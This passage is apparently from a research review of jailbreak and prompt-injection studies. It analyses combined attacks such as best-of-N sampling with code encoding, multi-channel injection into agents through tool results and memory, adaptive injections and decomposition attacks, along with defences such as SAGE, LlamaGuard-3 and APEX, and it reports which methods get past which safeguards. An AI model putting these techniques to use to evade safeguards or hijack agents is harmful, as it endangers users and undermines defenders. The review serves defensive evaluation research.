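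An attacker needs only one good pair, however rare such pairs are, but that pair has to be better than the attacker's other options. Validity compares a pair only with its own parts. If pairs with fiction never beat fiction, the valid pairs all consist of weaker rewrites. The best of those rewrites scored 16.3% on DeepSeek, 24.4% on GPT-3.5 and 13.9% on GPT-4. A pair could double those rates and still be well behind a fictional scenario, so an attacker with a single prompt to send would probably have been better off with fiction.

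A weaker pair could still matter if the developer trains the model to resist fictional scenarios, or if the pair works on prompts where fiction fails. Fiction failed on 53% of prompts on GPT-4, which leaves many on which a pair could succeed. Bugnot and colleagues report only success rates, so we can't tell whether any pair succeeded on those prompts.

Their experiment also differs greatly from an attack on a deployed agent. The targets were chat models that returned text and had no tools to misuse, and the researchers did not add a separate filter or monitor. They acknowledge that longer chains or an attacker who adapts the order could do better. The low pass rate therefore describes blind chaining, which a capable attacker would not use.

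### Chosen combinations on 2026 models

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested larger combinations on much newer chat models, including the providers' own safeguards. They collected 67 techniques and built each attack from one that carries the harmful request, optional additions, at most one transformation such as an encoding, and an optional follow-up message. They allowed only one transformation because chained transformations tend to produce prompts that the model can't read, which is much the same problem that made the obfuscation pairs fail.

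One set of 1,000 combinations was random, except that it was spread evenly across the techniques that carry the request. An experienced tester chose another 500. Timm and colleagues counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 chosen combinations |
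|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

On Grok 4.5, 6% of random combinations were universal, compared with 77% of the chosen ones, so the random rate is a poor measure of what a skilled attacker can achieve. Even random search was cheap on the weaker models. Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker with their tools would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

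Much of the tester's improvement could come from using good techniques and dropping bad ones, rather than from finding combinations that work especially well together. For each technique, the researchers compared random combinations that included it with those that did not. The five techniques that the tester favoured most strongly over random choice all raised success on average, while five that it left out had negligible or negative effects. The researchers did not test each technique alone and then in pairs, so they can't separate the two explanations.

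Some techniques' effects also varied between models and areas, while a few techniques helped almost everywhere. Transfer therefore looks somewhat better here than in the older pairwise test, although an average effect across many combinations is not the same as a particular pair working on several models.

The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't rule out a working combination. No successes in 1,000 random draws is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. Timm and colleagues put the number of possible variants at more than 100 million, so at a rate of 0.3%, hundreds of thousands would work. They also excluded attacks that adapt to the target's answers, which they expect to be more effective against the most robust models.

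### Diminishing returns from more parts

If two parts work better than one, an attacker might keep adding more. In *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks*, Tian and Tandon (2026) measured the effect of adding parts to a different kind of combination, in which a language model merges a harmful request with ordinary tasks such as translation or sentence classification. The added tasks are harmless, so the measures used for pairs of attacks don't apply, but the experiment can still show how success changes with the number of tasks combined.

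The experiment used 100 harmful requests and bundles of two to six tasks, including the harmful one. Success is cumulative, so a request counts as broken at size four if any bundle of up to four tasks broke it.

| Model | Request alone | Up to two tasks | Up to six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3% | 86% | 96% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 0% | 35% | 73% |

The first added task accounted for most of the gain on Qwen3-4B and almost half on the other model. Beyond three tasks, each increase in the number of tasks added at most 7 percentage points on either model.

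Some of this flattening is unavoidable because bundles of two left few requests to break. On Qwen3-4B, only 14 remained unbroken, and larger bundles broke 10 of them.

The number of attempts is a more serious problem. Tian and Tandon sent each plain request once but 20 different bundles at every larger size, so by size six the attacker had made 101 attempts per request. The jump from 3% to 86% therefore combines the effects of bundling and 20 extra tries. When Nguyen and colleagues only repeated unchanged requests, the apparent success rate reached 100% if they checked just for refusal phrases, and 50% under a stricter judge.

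Twenty rewordings of the harmful request with no added tasks would have been a better control than sending the identical request 20 times, because Tian and Tandon set the target models to give their most likely answer each time. To isolate the effect of bundle size, they could also have compared 100 bundles of two tasks with 100 bundles spread over all five sizes.

Another of their measurements suggests that the number of tries matters a lot. A separate judge scored how fully each answer carried out the harmful request, from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, the average score was 0.105 for plain requests and 0.092 for bundles of two. On Mistral-7B, it fell from 0.233 for plain requests to 0.106 for bundles of two and 0.061 for bundles of six, even though cumulative success rose from 60% to 99%. A few successes among many attempts could produce this pattern. The averages include refusals, so they don't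 show that the successful answers were less complete.

How the tasks were merged also mattered. When a smaller model wrote the prompts from the same bundles, cumulative success at size six fell from 73% to 57% on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, but only from 96% to 95% on Qwen3-4B, which was much easier to break.

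## Repeated sampling combined with a code encoding

In Tian and Tandon's experiment, the extra attempts made it hard to isolate the effect of bundling. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang and colleagues make extra attempts part of the attack, combining repeated sampling with an encoding that presents a harmful request as a programming task. They test the combination on defended models. Under a defence called SAGE, the encoding succeeded on 4.69% of requests with one attempt, and repeated sampling of scrambled text succeeded on 3.0%. The combination succeeded on 67%, about nine times the sum of the two.

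Zhang and colleagues call this superadditive, but the comparison uses the unequal budgets mentioned earlier, with one attempt for the encoding in the first figure and 100 in the last. The paper also reports a better-controlled experiment, with a less dramatic result.

### The ingredients and the defences

The repeated sampling comes from best-of-N, which sends randomly altered copies of a request, with shuffled letters or random capitals, until one works. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both 2024 models, with 10,000 altered prompts per request. The 2024 preprint found no significant relationship between the alterations and the content of the request. The attack seems to work by making many attempts rather than by finding the right alteration for each request.

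The other technique, CodeAttack, turns the request into an unfinished program and asks the model to complete it. It always produces the same prompt for the same request, so Zhang and colleagues sent that prompt 100 times and relied on random variation in the model's answers. A model normally picks each word partly at random, to a degree set by its "temperature", so the same prompt can get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next.

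The combination therefore keeps best-of-N's sampling budget but drops its character noise. The 3.0% in the sum of the parts, however, comes from best-of-N with that noise, which is its distinctive feature.

Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025), who developed SAGE, noticed that models are good at recognising jailbreak prompts but often comply with them anyway. SAGE wraps each request in instructions to check for harm and then either refuse or help, all in a single reply. Zhang and colleagues cite a reported average defence success rate of 99%.

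They also tested gates, which are input classifiers that block a prompt or pass it to the model. The main gate here is the openly available LlamaGuard-3.

### The result under SAGE

Each condition used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public set, with 100 attempts per request. GPT-5-mini judged the resulting 10,000 answers. A request counts as broken if at least one of its 100 attempts succeeded.

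| Model under SAGE | Encoding, 1 attempt | Character noise, 100 attempts | Encoding, 100 attempts | Encoding, 100 attempts, actionable answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.7% | 3% | 67% (51–70) | 24% (13–28) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.8% | 0% | 22% (11–27) | 8% (3–13) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2% | 0% | 15% (5–17) | 1% (0–3) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.2% | 2% | 22% (13–29) | 6% |

The ranges are 95% bootstrap intervals, which Zhang and colleagues calculated by repeatedly resampling their data. Resampling can drop a request's only success but can't add a success to a request that had none, so the intervals are too low, and their lower ends are more useful than their upper ends. In a simulation by the researchers, such intervals contained the true value in only 4% of datasets, although the lower end never exceeded it.

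The last column comes from a second round of grading, which counted an answer as actionable if it contained specifics someone could use, such as named materials, quantities or a concrete procedure. On Llama-3.1-8B, 53% of the answers judged successful had no such specifics and only restated the task or filled the program with placeholders. Zhang and colleagues say defenders should base their plans on the 24% figure.

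### One attempt against a hundred

The 4.7% and 67% success rates come from the same 10,000 answers, 100 for each of 100 requests. Of those answers, 469 were successes, which gives the 4.7% rate for one attempt. At least one attempt succeeded on 67 of the requests, which gives the 67% rate for 100 attempts. The gap between the two rates shows only that an attack that sometimes works will work on more requests if the attacker keeps trying.

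Comparing the combination's success rate with the sum of the separate rates would give a large multiple even if the two techniques did not interact. Suppose an encoded request has an independent 1% chance of success on each attempt and the plain request never works. One encoded attempt succeeds 1% of the time, a hundred plain attempts never succeed, and a hundred encoded attempts succeed at least once on 63% of requests. The combined rate is then 63 times the sum of the separate rates.

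The largest multiple in the paper, 75, comes from Gemma, the model on which the encoding was weakest. Gemma's 10,000 answers included 22 successes, spread over 15 requests. With so few successes, hardly any fall on the same request, so the multiple approaches its maximum of 100.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates have this kind of flaw. It likens them to a medical study that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. A larger sample would not fix this, because the two numbers measure different things.

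As with the repeated attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, a hundred attempts gained less than independent tries at the average success rate would, because some requests are easier than others. Such independent tries would break 99% of requests on Llama-3.1-8B, 83% on Qwen and 20% on Gemma, but the measured rates were 67%, 22% and 15%. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a paper on how best-of-N success grows with the number of attempts, treats it as well established that a single shared success rate gives an exponential, while averaging over rates that vary between requests gives a power law or something close to one.

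The shape matters for predicting what an attacker could do with more attempts. Zhang and colleagues tried to extrapolate beyond 100 attempts with a statistical model of how success rates vary between requests. Its estimate for Llama-3.1-8B at 100 attempts was 55%, but they had measured 67%, so they drew no conclusions about larger numbers of attempts.

A fair comparison gives every condition the same number of attempts, here 100. On Llama-3.1-8B under SAGE, plain wording succeeded on 7 of 100 requests, character noise on 3 and the code encoding on 67. The encoding's gain of 60 over plain wording has an interval of 49 to 70, so it clearly makes a large difference when the number of attempts is fixed. This shows that the encoding beats SAGE on this model, but it does not test whether two techniques reinforce each other.

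Without the defence, the two attacks would have looked about equally effective at the same budget. On undefended Llama-3.1-8B, character noise broke 89 requests and the encoding broke 95, although the encoding succeeded on half of all attempts and the noise on only 11%.

### Encoding and paraphrasing, separately and together

The better test of combination gives the attacker 100 attempts on Llama-3.1-8B in every condition. It varies whether the prompt uses the code encoding and whether the attacker sends the same wording every time or a new paraphrase on each attempt. To combine the two techniques, the attacker paraphrases the request and then encodes the paraphrase.

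| Requests broken, of 100 | No defence | SAGE | LlamaGuard-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, same wording | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Paraphrases | 69 | not tested | 52 |
| Code encoding, same wording | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Code encoding of paraphrases | 99 | 74 | 57 |

SAGE and LlamaGuard-3 have nearly opposite weaknesses. Under SAGE, the encoding accounts for almost all of the success, and adding paraphrases gains 7 requests (interval −2 to 16). Under LlamaGuard-3, paraphrasing accounts for almost all of the success, and adding the encoding gains 5 requests (interval −8 to 17).

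Zhang and colleagues don't calculate an expected combined effect for the two factors, but the LlamaGuard-3 and undefended columns contain all four conditions, so the earlier yardsticks apply. The predictions in the next table are calculated from the published counts.

| Yardstick | LlamaGuard-3 | No defence |
|---|---|---|
| Best part | 52 | 95 |
| Independence | 56 | 97 |
| Sum | 60 | 112 |
| Log-odds | 75 | 98 |
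| Measured | 57 | 99 |

Against the gate, the combined attack broke 57 requests, one more than independence predicts and three fewer than the sum. Those two rules predict gains of 4 and 8 over paraphrasing alone, and the interval on the measured gain, −8 to 17, includes both, so the result can't distinguish them. Log-odds predicts a gain of 23, well outside the interval, but that prediction depends on the plain wording having broken five requests. If it had broken eight, log-odds would predict 65 broken requests for the combined attack, and the discrepancy would no longer be clear. With no defense, the encoding alone broke 95 requests, which left almost no room for a combined effect.

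So encoding and paraphrasing look close to independent against this gate, and they are certainly nowhere near nine times the sum of their parts.

We can't say the same for SAGE because paraphrases alone, one of the four conditions, wasn't tested. If paraphrases alone would break fewer than 14 requests, the measured 74 is more than the sum predicts. If they would break more than 27, it is less than independence predicts. Otherwise, it falls between the two predictions. We can't substitute the character-noise result, because different kinds of variation can have very different effects. Against LlamaGuard-3, noise broke 16 requests and paraphrases broke 52.

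The number of requests that either paraphrasing or the encoding broke when used separately (the union) is also unknown, though here the data should exist. Zhang and colleagues released a verdict for every attempt in nearly all their experiments. Someone could use those verdicts to count the requests that only the encoded paraphrases broke, without sending new prompts.

Near-independence in the totals may also hide an interaction. Paraphrases got at least one attempt through LlamaGuard-3 on 86 requests, but the model gave a harmful answer on only 52 of them. The fixed encoding got through on 14 requests and drew harmful answers on 13. This looks like the both-needed structure, with paraphrasing to get past the filter and the encoding to overcome refusal, which should have made the combination very strong.

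Adding the encoding didn't help overall, probably because it made the paraphrases easier for the classifier to catch. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many requests got past the classifier as encoded paraphrases. But in their other gate tests, the encoding succeeded on 88% to 100% of the requests that got through. If that holds here, 57 broken requests imply that 57 to 65 got through, well below the 86 for paraphrases alone. The encoding would then have made the model easier to break but the classifier harder to get past, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

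### Why the two defences differ

The encoding's success rate per attempt was almost the same under both defences, 4.7% with SAGE and 5.1% with LlamaGuard-3. After 100 attempts, the encoding had succeeded on 67 requests with SAGE and 13 with LlamaGuard-3.

A gate classifies only the prompt, so sending the same prompt again usually gets the same result. LlamaGuard-3 let the encoded prompt through all 100 times on 10 requests, blocked it all 100 times on 86, and gave mixed results on four. Character noise changes the prompt on each attempt, which gives the attacker 100 separate chances per request. It got through on 2.6% of attempts, compared with 13.2% for the encoding, but it got through at least once on 53 requests, compared with 14 for the encoding.

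But the variation has to affect something the classifier is sensitive to. Zhang and colleagues also built a gate that standardises the text before classifying it with WildGuard. Character noise got through this gate on 93 requests and paraphrases on 67, whereas paraphrases did better at LlamaGuard-3. They had predicted that paraphrases would do better at both gates. The near-independence in the factorial experiment could therefore be specific to LlamaGuard-3, the only gate they tested with all four conditions.

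SAGE's verdict on the same request can vary between attempts, because the model writes its safety judgement in the same reply as its answer, with the same randomness. Each attempt is therefore another chance for a wrong judgement. To measure the effect of this randomness, Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack with the model's temperature set to zero, which removes nearly all of it. They compared SAGE with SelfDefend, a defence that uses a separate model, always run at temperature zero, to check whether the request is harmful.

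| Requests broken, normal temperature → zero | No defence | SAGE | SelfDefend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the randomness cut the attack's reach by 73% under SAGE and by 14% with no defence. On all four models, the proportional drop was larger under SAGE than under SelfDefend or with no defence, though on the 70B model the difference between SAGE and SelfDefend could be chance.

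One objection is that the result is true by definition, because changing the target's temperature can't affect a separate model that always runs at zero. Zhang and colleagues reply that the size of the effect was not guaranteed. They estimate that SAGE's random verdict adds 1.9 to 6.8 times as much vulnerability as randomness in the undefended model's answers does. Their reply seems fair, although temperature also affects a model's behavior in other ways, and the comparison with the undefended model can't account for all of them.

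Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers should not combine screening and answering in one reply. The table supports this less strongly than it first appears to, because at normal temperature SAGE lost fewer requests than SelfDefend on Qwen and Gemma, despite its random verdict. A fixed verdict protects against an attacker who resends the same prompt, but it doesn't help if the verdict is wrong. They also didn't measure the delay, extra computation or additional refusals of harmless requests that a separate screening call might cause.

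SAGE's performance depends largely on how each model responds to the instruction to check for harm. Qwen and Gemma refused on about 97% of encoded attempts, and Llama-3.3-70B refused on 69.5%. Llama-3.1-8B tended to analyse the request at length and clearly refused only a third of the time.

Requiring the model to finish its analysis with an explicit verdict made SAGE worse on every model, although Zhang and colleagues had predicted that it would help. On Qwen, the number of broken requests rose from 22 to 86.

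Comparing defences only by their results per attempt can also be misleading. Gemma gave no harmful answer on 99.8% of attempts under SAGE, compared with 95.6% behind LlamaGuard-3. Yet 100 attempts broke 12 requests under SAGE and 10 behind LlamaGuard-3, because SAGE's few failures were spread across many requests while LlamaGuard-3's were concentrated on a handful. A tester who reported only the rate per attempt would make SAGE look much safer, even though the two defences differ little against an attacker with 100 attempts.

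### Limits of the evidence

The experiments tested four open-weight chat models without tools, not agents. Zhang and colleagues describe testing the leading closed models as the natural next step. They ran the factorial experiment only on Llama-3.1-8B, the model on which SAGE did worst. They suggest combining SAGE with a gate, since each resists the attacks that break the other, but they did not test the combination.

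All the success counts depend on one judge, GPT-5-mini. When Zhang and colleagues rescored the same answers with WildGuard, the encoding's result under SAGE rose from 67 to 72 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 15 to 25 on Gemma, but fell from 22 to 12 on Qwen. The encoding still did far better than character noise on Llama-3.1-8B, but the effect sizes for the smaller results are uncertain. One of the researchers had labelled 100 answers by hand to validate GPT-5-mini, but none of them came from the four models tested here or from repeated sampling.

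Chance also affects the results, mainly where successes are rare. A rerun with a different random seed changed the result from 67 to 69 on Llama-3.1-8B, but from 15 to 8 on Gemma.

The paper also discloses an error in its version of the code encoding, where the program that the model had to complete contradicted its own instructions. Zhang and colleagues corrected this partway through the project, but the headline 67% result and the factorial results come from the faulty version. Two later runs with the corrected encoding broke 61 and 59 requests under SAGE, so about 60% is probably a better estimate for the attack as originally published. The temperature experiment used the corrected version.

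Zhang and colleagues had made a more serious mistake earlier, when they ran the models at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. The encoded prompt never changed either, so the 100 attempts were one attempt repeated, with small differences caused by the serving software. Every stored answer looked normal, and they found the problem only when they counted the distinct prompts. They then reran all the experiments at normal temperature.

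They now recommend that testers report the number of distinct answers per request, divided by the number of attempts. In their repaired main experiments, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1. A low value needs investigating, but it doesn't always mean the test is broken. A gate that blocks every attempt also produces a low value, because it returns the same refusal each time.

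## Several routes of injection into one agent

The rewrites and encodings in the last two sections reached a chat model through a single prompt. An attacker targeting an agent can also try several routes in one attack, for example by planting instructions in both a tool result and the agent's stored notes.

Agent Security Bench (ASB), a benchmark from 2024, tested attacks by several routes on 13 language models that are now obsolete. Its agents work in ten settings, including e-commerce and finance, and have more than 400 tools in total. In a direct injection, the attacker's instruction arrives in the user's prompt. The instruction can also arrive in the results that tools return, and ASB's term for this is observation prompt injection. Memory poisoning puts false records in the memory that the agent consults for new tasks. A mixed attack uses more than one method in the same run.

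### What an average of 84% can hide

Mixed attacks had the highest average success rate of any attack type in ASB, 84.30%. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) quotes that average without the rates for the separate routes. The average alone doesn't show that the routes reinforce each other.

To see why, suppose that an attack combines three equally effective routes and that the agent never does the attacker's task without an attack. The table shows the mixed attack's predicted success rate if the routes' separate rates add up, and if the routes succeed independently of each other.

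| Success of each route alone | Independence | Sum | A mixed rate of 84% would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 60% | above both |
| 28% | 63% | 84% | equal to the sum |
| 46% | 84% | 138% | equal to independence |
| 60% | 94% | 180% | below both |

The same 84% success rate could therefore be superadditive or well below the rate expected if the routes were independent. Real routes are also unlikely to be equally effective. If direct injection alone succeeded 80% of the time, the other routes would have added only about four percentage points.

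Averaging over models makes the comparison even harder. Suppose two routes each succeed on 50% of tasks, averaged over two models. If the routes are independent, the predicted success rate for the pair is 75% when we calculate it from these averages. If we calculate it for each model first and then average, the prediction depends on each route's success rate on each model.

| | Model X, routes A and B | Model Y, routes A and B | Average of the two independence baselines |
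|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes work on the same model | 90% and 90% | 10% and 10% | 59% |
| Each route works on a different model | 90% and 10% | 10% and 90% | 91% |

A mixed attack that averaged 84% would beat the naive prediction of 75% in both cases, but in the second case it would fall short of the 91% predicted by assuming independence for each model separately. Adding the rates is no more reliable, since it gives 100% in both cases, which in the first case is the average of 20% and an impossible 180%.

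*APEX* tested one of ASB's routes, injection through tool results, on an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model. Without a defence, the injections succeeded in 59.80% of cases. We can't subtract this rate from the 2024 average for mixed attacks because the models are different.

ASB also favours the attacker by giving the agent extra tools made for the attack. On AgentDojo, where the set of tools is fixed, injections against the same undefended agent succeeded only 17.01% of the time. The gap was even larger under spotlighting, a defence that marks off untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. Attacks then succeeded 0.16% of the time on AgentDojo and 51.13% on ASB.

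*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives results for both the original and a revised version of ASB. A fair test of mixed attacks would need each model's separate and combined rates from the same version.

### User messages with and without altered tool results

*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison. The researchers generated 1,600 scenarios, each with a harmful goal, a prepared environment and a script to check whether the harm occurred. They then tested four agent frameworks: Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and Hermes.

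An attacking model interacts with the agent for up to ten turns and revises its approach after each reply. In the "single-channel" setting, it writes the user's messages and the tools return their true results. In the "multi-channel" setting, it can also alter some of the tool results by adding text before or after the real content or by replacing it. The ten-turn limit applies to both settings.

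| Framework | User messages only | User messages and tool results | Change in points | Change in the share of failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 95.2% | 93.1% | −2.1 | up 44% |
| Codex | 91.1% | 95.8% | +4.7 | down 53% |
| OpenClaw | 82.8% | 89.1% | +6.3 | down 37% |
| Hermes | 93.4% | 97.8% | +4.4 | down 67% |
| Average | 90.6% | 93.9% | +3.3 | down 35% |

The last column is calculated from the published rates. Attacks through user messages alone succeeded 90.6% of the time on average, so adding a second channel could raise the rate by at most 9.4 points, and it achieved about a third of that. OpenClaw had the largest rise in points, mostly because its starting rate was the lowest. Adding altered tool results eliminated a larger share of the failed attacks on Codex and Hermes.

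Feng and colleagues infer from the small average gain that the user's messages are the main weakness and that tool results matter less. That doesn't follow, because adding tool results would produce just as small a gain if they also succeeded 90% of the time on their own, mostly on the same scenarios.

The missing experiment is an attack through tool results alone. For OpenClaw, adding the separate success rates would give the measured 89.1% if tool results alone succeeded 6.3% of the time, while assuming independence would give it if they succeeded 37% of the time. Both figures assume that the harm never happens without an attack. If the actual rate were between the two, the combination would succeed less often than the sum predicts but more often than independence predicts. If it were above 37%, the combination would fall below both predictions. A high rate is plausible because tool-result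 injections succeeded 59.80% of the time on ASB, although the scenarios and agents were different.

The study's benign runs can't fill the gap in the baseline because they measure how often the agent completes a legitimate task (70.5% on average), not how often it causes the harm unprompted. Feng and colleagues nevertheless compare that figure with the 90.6% for single-channel attacks and attribute the 20.1-point difference to the attacker's ability to adapt. But as they explain elsewhere in the paper, a benign run has to get the whole task right, while an attack needs only one harmful effect. To measure the value of adapting, they would have to run the same attacks without letting the attacker revise them.

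### Why the frameworks differed

Claude Code was the only framework on which the second channel lowered the success rate. Feng and colleagues suggest that Claude Code's filters are better at detecting injected content, and that the injection may cause additional refusals. This is possible, but the attacker may also have undermined the attack. If the attacker replaces a file's contents with an instruction to leak them, the agent no longer has the contents to leak.

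They explain OpenClaw's increase differently, suggesting that altered tool results bypass the caution it applies to user messages. Runs with altered tool results and an honest user would help test both explanations.

The paper lists GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and GLM-5.2 among its underlying models, but no Claude model. Its results for the "Claude Code" framework may therefore reveal little about how Anthropic's own models respond to a second channel.

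Some of the differences might come from infrastructure failures rather than the attacks. The success rate counts a run that ends in such a failure as a failed attack, and Feng and colleagues report that these failures were more common on OpenClaw. If the attack succeeded in 92% of completed OpenClaw runs in both settings, but 10% of the single-channel runs crashed and only about 3% of the multi-channel runs did, the difference in crash rates alone would produce the whole gain of 6.3 points. Separate crash rates for the two settings would show whether crashes explain the gain.

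The single-channel and multi-channel runs might also cover somewhat different scenarios. OpenClaw's overall success rate, including benign runs, is 70.3%, whereas equal numbers of runs in the three settings would give 76.6%. If the overall rate pools all runs, benign runs must make up at least half of OpenClaw's total, so the settings have unequal numbers of runs. A few points of difference between the single-channel and multi-channel rates could then reflect which scenarios are in each group. Comparing only the scenarios that OpenClaw completed in both settings would remove this effect.

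The scoring is stricter than in many of the chat experiments. A script has to confirm any success the attacking model reports, preferably from the final state of the environment, such as a message that the agent sent, but a reported failure is counted without a check. A script can also miss unusual forms of harm. In a small study of a coding agent, Singh and Srinivasa found three disclosures of secrets that their detector, fixed before the runs, had missed. A second channel that led agents to leak data in such forms would look less effective than it was.

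The experiment also assumes an unusually powerful attacker, who writes the user's messages and controls what the tools return. Such an attacker could exist, for example a malicious user who owns a website that the agent visits. But in the earlier example of an applicant who plants text in both a résumé and a website, the user is honest, so the user's instructions compete with the planted text instead of being part of the attack. The résumé example could therefore turn out quite differently.

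Controlling the user's messages was enough for an attack to succeed in more than 80% of scenarios on every framework, and altering tool results as well made little difference in absolute terms. To learn whether the two channels reinforce each other, testers would need a setup with much lower success rates, to leave room for an increase. They would also need to add the two missing conditions, altered tool results alone and the plain harmful request.

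### Improving the attack on a single route

Instead of adding a second route, an attacker can write a better injection for the first. *APEX* tests this by taking cases from published benchmarks and applying separately published attack methods to them. The paper uses three kinds of material that an agent reads: tool results from ASB, tool descriptions from a benchmark called MCPTox, and skills from one called SkillInject. (A skill is a reusable package of written instructions, often with small programs that the agent can run.)

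Each adaptive method suits one kind of malicious content. AutoDojo revises the injected instruction until it triggers the tool call the attacker wants. MCP-ITP rewrites a poisoned tool description using feedback from detectors and the agent's choice of tools. SkillJect disguises a skill's harmful action as a preliminary step that the workflow seems to require.

The researchers kept only the cases to which the relevant method applied, and ran both the original and adapted attacks on them. The agent's model, the benchmark's scoring rules and the judge stayed the same. For each benchmark, they compared their defence, also called APEX, with the two defences that had done best against the original attacks.

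| Material attacked | Defence | Original attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool results (ASB) | None | 41.00% | 86.25% |
| | MELON | 12.50% | 29.50% |
| | CaMeL | 10.75% | 26.25% |
| | APEX | 0% | 0% |
| Tool descriptions (MCPTox) | None | 31.87% | 53.85% |
| | MCPGuard | 0.22% | 7.91% |
| | ClawGuard | 15.60% | 39.56% |
| | APEX | 0% | 0% |
| Skills (SkillInject) | None | 22.73% | 47.73% |
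| | Dynamic Guardian | 6.82% | 34.09% |
| | TaskShield | 0% | 2.27% |
| | APEX | 0% | 0% |

On the undefended ASB agent, adaptation more than doubled the success rate, to 86.25%. An attack through tool results alone can reach about the same rate as ASB's average for mixed attacks. The models and cases differ, so we can't conclude which approach is better, but a success rate in the eighties is not evidence that several routes work together.

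The gains are large even when there is no defence to evade, so much of the improvement probably comes from more persuasive injections rather than from exploiting a weakness in a particular defence.

The adapted ASB attack also interfered less with the user's own task, which the undefended agent completed in 97.00% of cases, up from 83.25% under the original attack. Since the adapted attack succeeded in 86.25% of cases, the agent did what both the user and the attacker wanted in at least 83%. A user who checked only whether the task was finished would usually notice nothing wrong.

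Case selection affects how far these results generalise. With no defence, the original attack succeeded less often on the selected cases than on the full set in all three benchmarks (41.00% compared with 59.80% for ASB), so the selected cases left more room for improvement than the full benchmark would have.

The SkillInject comparison is small, too. Its percentages are all multiples of 1/44, which suggests 44 cases, so TaskShield's increase would be one extra successful attack. The APEX defence's perfect score on those cases would still be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 7%. The ASB and MCPTox percentages fit 400 and 455 cases, so the attack success rates of zero there are much more informative.

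This is a good test of how much adaptation helps, but it compares only two versions of an attack. A composition test would also need a single attack that combines techniques, and a count of the cases that at least one version broke, since the adapted attack might fail on some cases where the original succeeded.

### Checking the action instead of the route

The APEX defence is relevant to attacks through several routes because it depends little on where an instruction came from. Before the agent reads any untrusted material, APEX turns the user's request into a fixed contract that lists the permitted actions and the permitted sources for their details. If the user asks the agent to pay Alice, the contract might allow one payment to the account number in the address book.

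When the agent proposes an action, a first check called WRAP works backwards to see whether the contract justifies it. An attacker could ask for a payment to a different account in an email, on a web page, or in both. In every case the agent proposes a payment that the contract doesn't allow, so the second copy of the instruction shouldn't help the attacker.

A second check, PLANT, looks for permitted actions that use information the task didn't authorise. It replaces some of the untrusted content with unique markers that the agent would have no reason to pass on in a legitimate run. If a marker appears in a proposed action, the defence stops the action.

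How much the PLANT and WRAP checks each contribute depends on the route. On the full ASB set, removing PLANT left the attack success rate at zero, but removing WRAP raised it to 57.60%, almost the undefended rate. On MCPTox, the rate was 6.45% without PLANT, 4.15% without WRAP and zero with both, compared with 36.20% undefended. Someone who tested only on ASB might have concluded that PLANT was useless.

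*APEX* also includes SCR-Bench, a 2026 benchmark by Xie and colleagues whose attacks combine otherwise legitimate skills into harmful sequences. The APEX defence cut the attack success rate there to zero, while some competing defences made the agent much worse at its intended tasks.

None of the three adaptive tests combines different kinds of material, such as a poisoned skill and a poisoned tool result in the same run. The argument that a second route adds nothing is plausible, but these tests do not cover it. The paper also acknowledges exceptions. If the user tells the agent to carry out whatever tasks an email contains, no contract written in advance can fully specify which actions are legitimate. An attacker can also do harm within the contract, for example by controlling the content of a reply that the user authorised.

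The defence also treats the user's request as fully trusted. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, the attacker writes that request, so the contract could authorise the harmful action from the start. We therefore can't infer from the APEX defence's zeros how it would do against either of their attacks, even though one includes the kind of altered tool results it is designed to resist.

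## Harmful tasks split into subtasks, with and without probe evasion

In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. Because no single request achieves the goal, the useful comparisons are between the whole task and the split task, and between defences that check a single step and those that check many steps together.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* why checking requests one at a time fails. Such a check has to treat identical requests the same way, whoever sends them. Ordinary users ask for the same subtasks that the attacker needs, so blocking a subtask hurts those users and allowing it helps the attacker. A more accurate classifier would not solve this, because nothing in the request itself distinguishes the attacker from an ordinary user.

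### DecompBench

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) measured how much splitting a harmful task into subtasks helps attacks on agents. Its benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks in an office environment with databases, code repositories, chat and cloud storage. The tasks include data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit logs. The researchers built them from 101 hand-written outlines, each a set of steps in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Other benchmarks split tasks that were not designed to be split, so some of the subtasks still reveal the harmful purpose.

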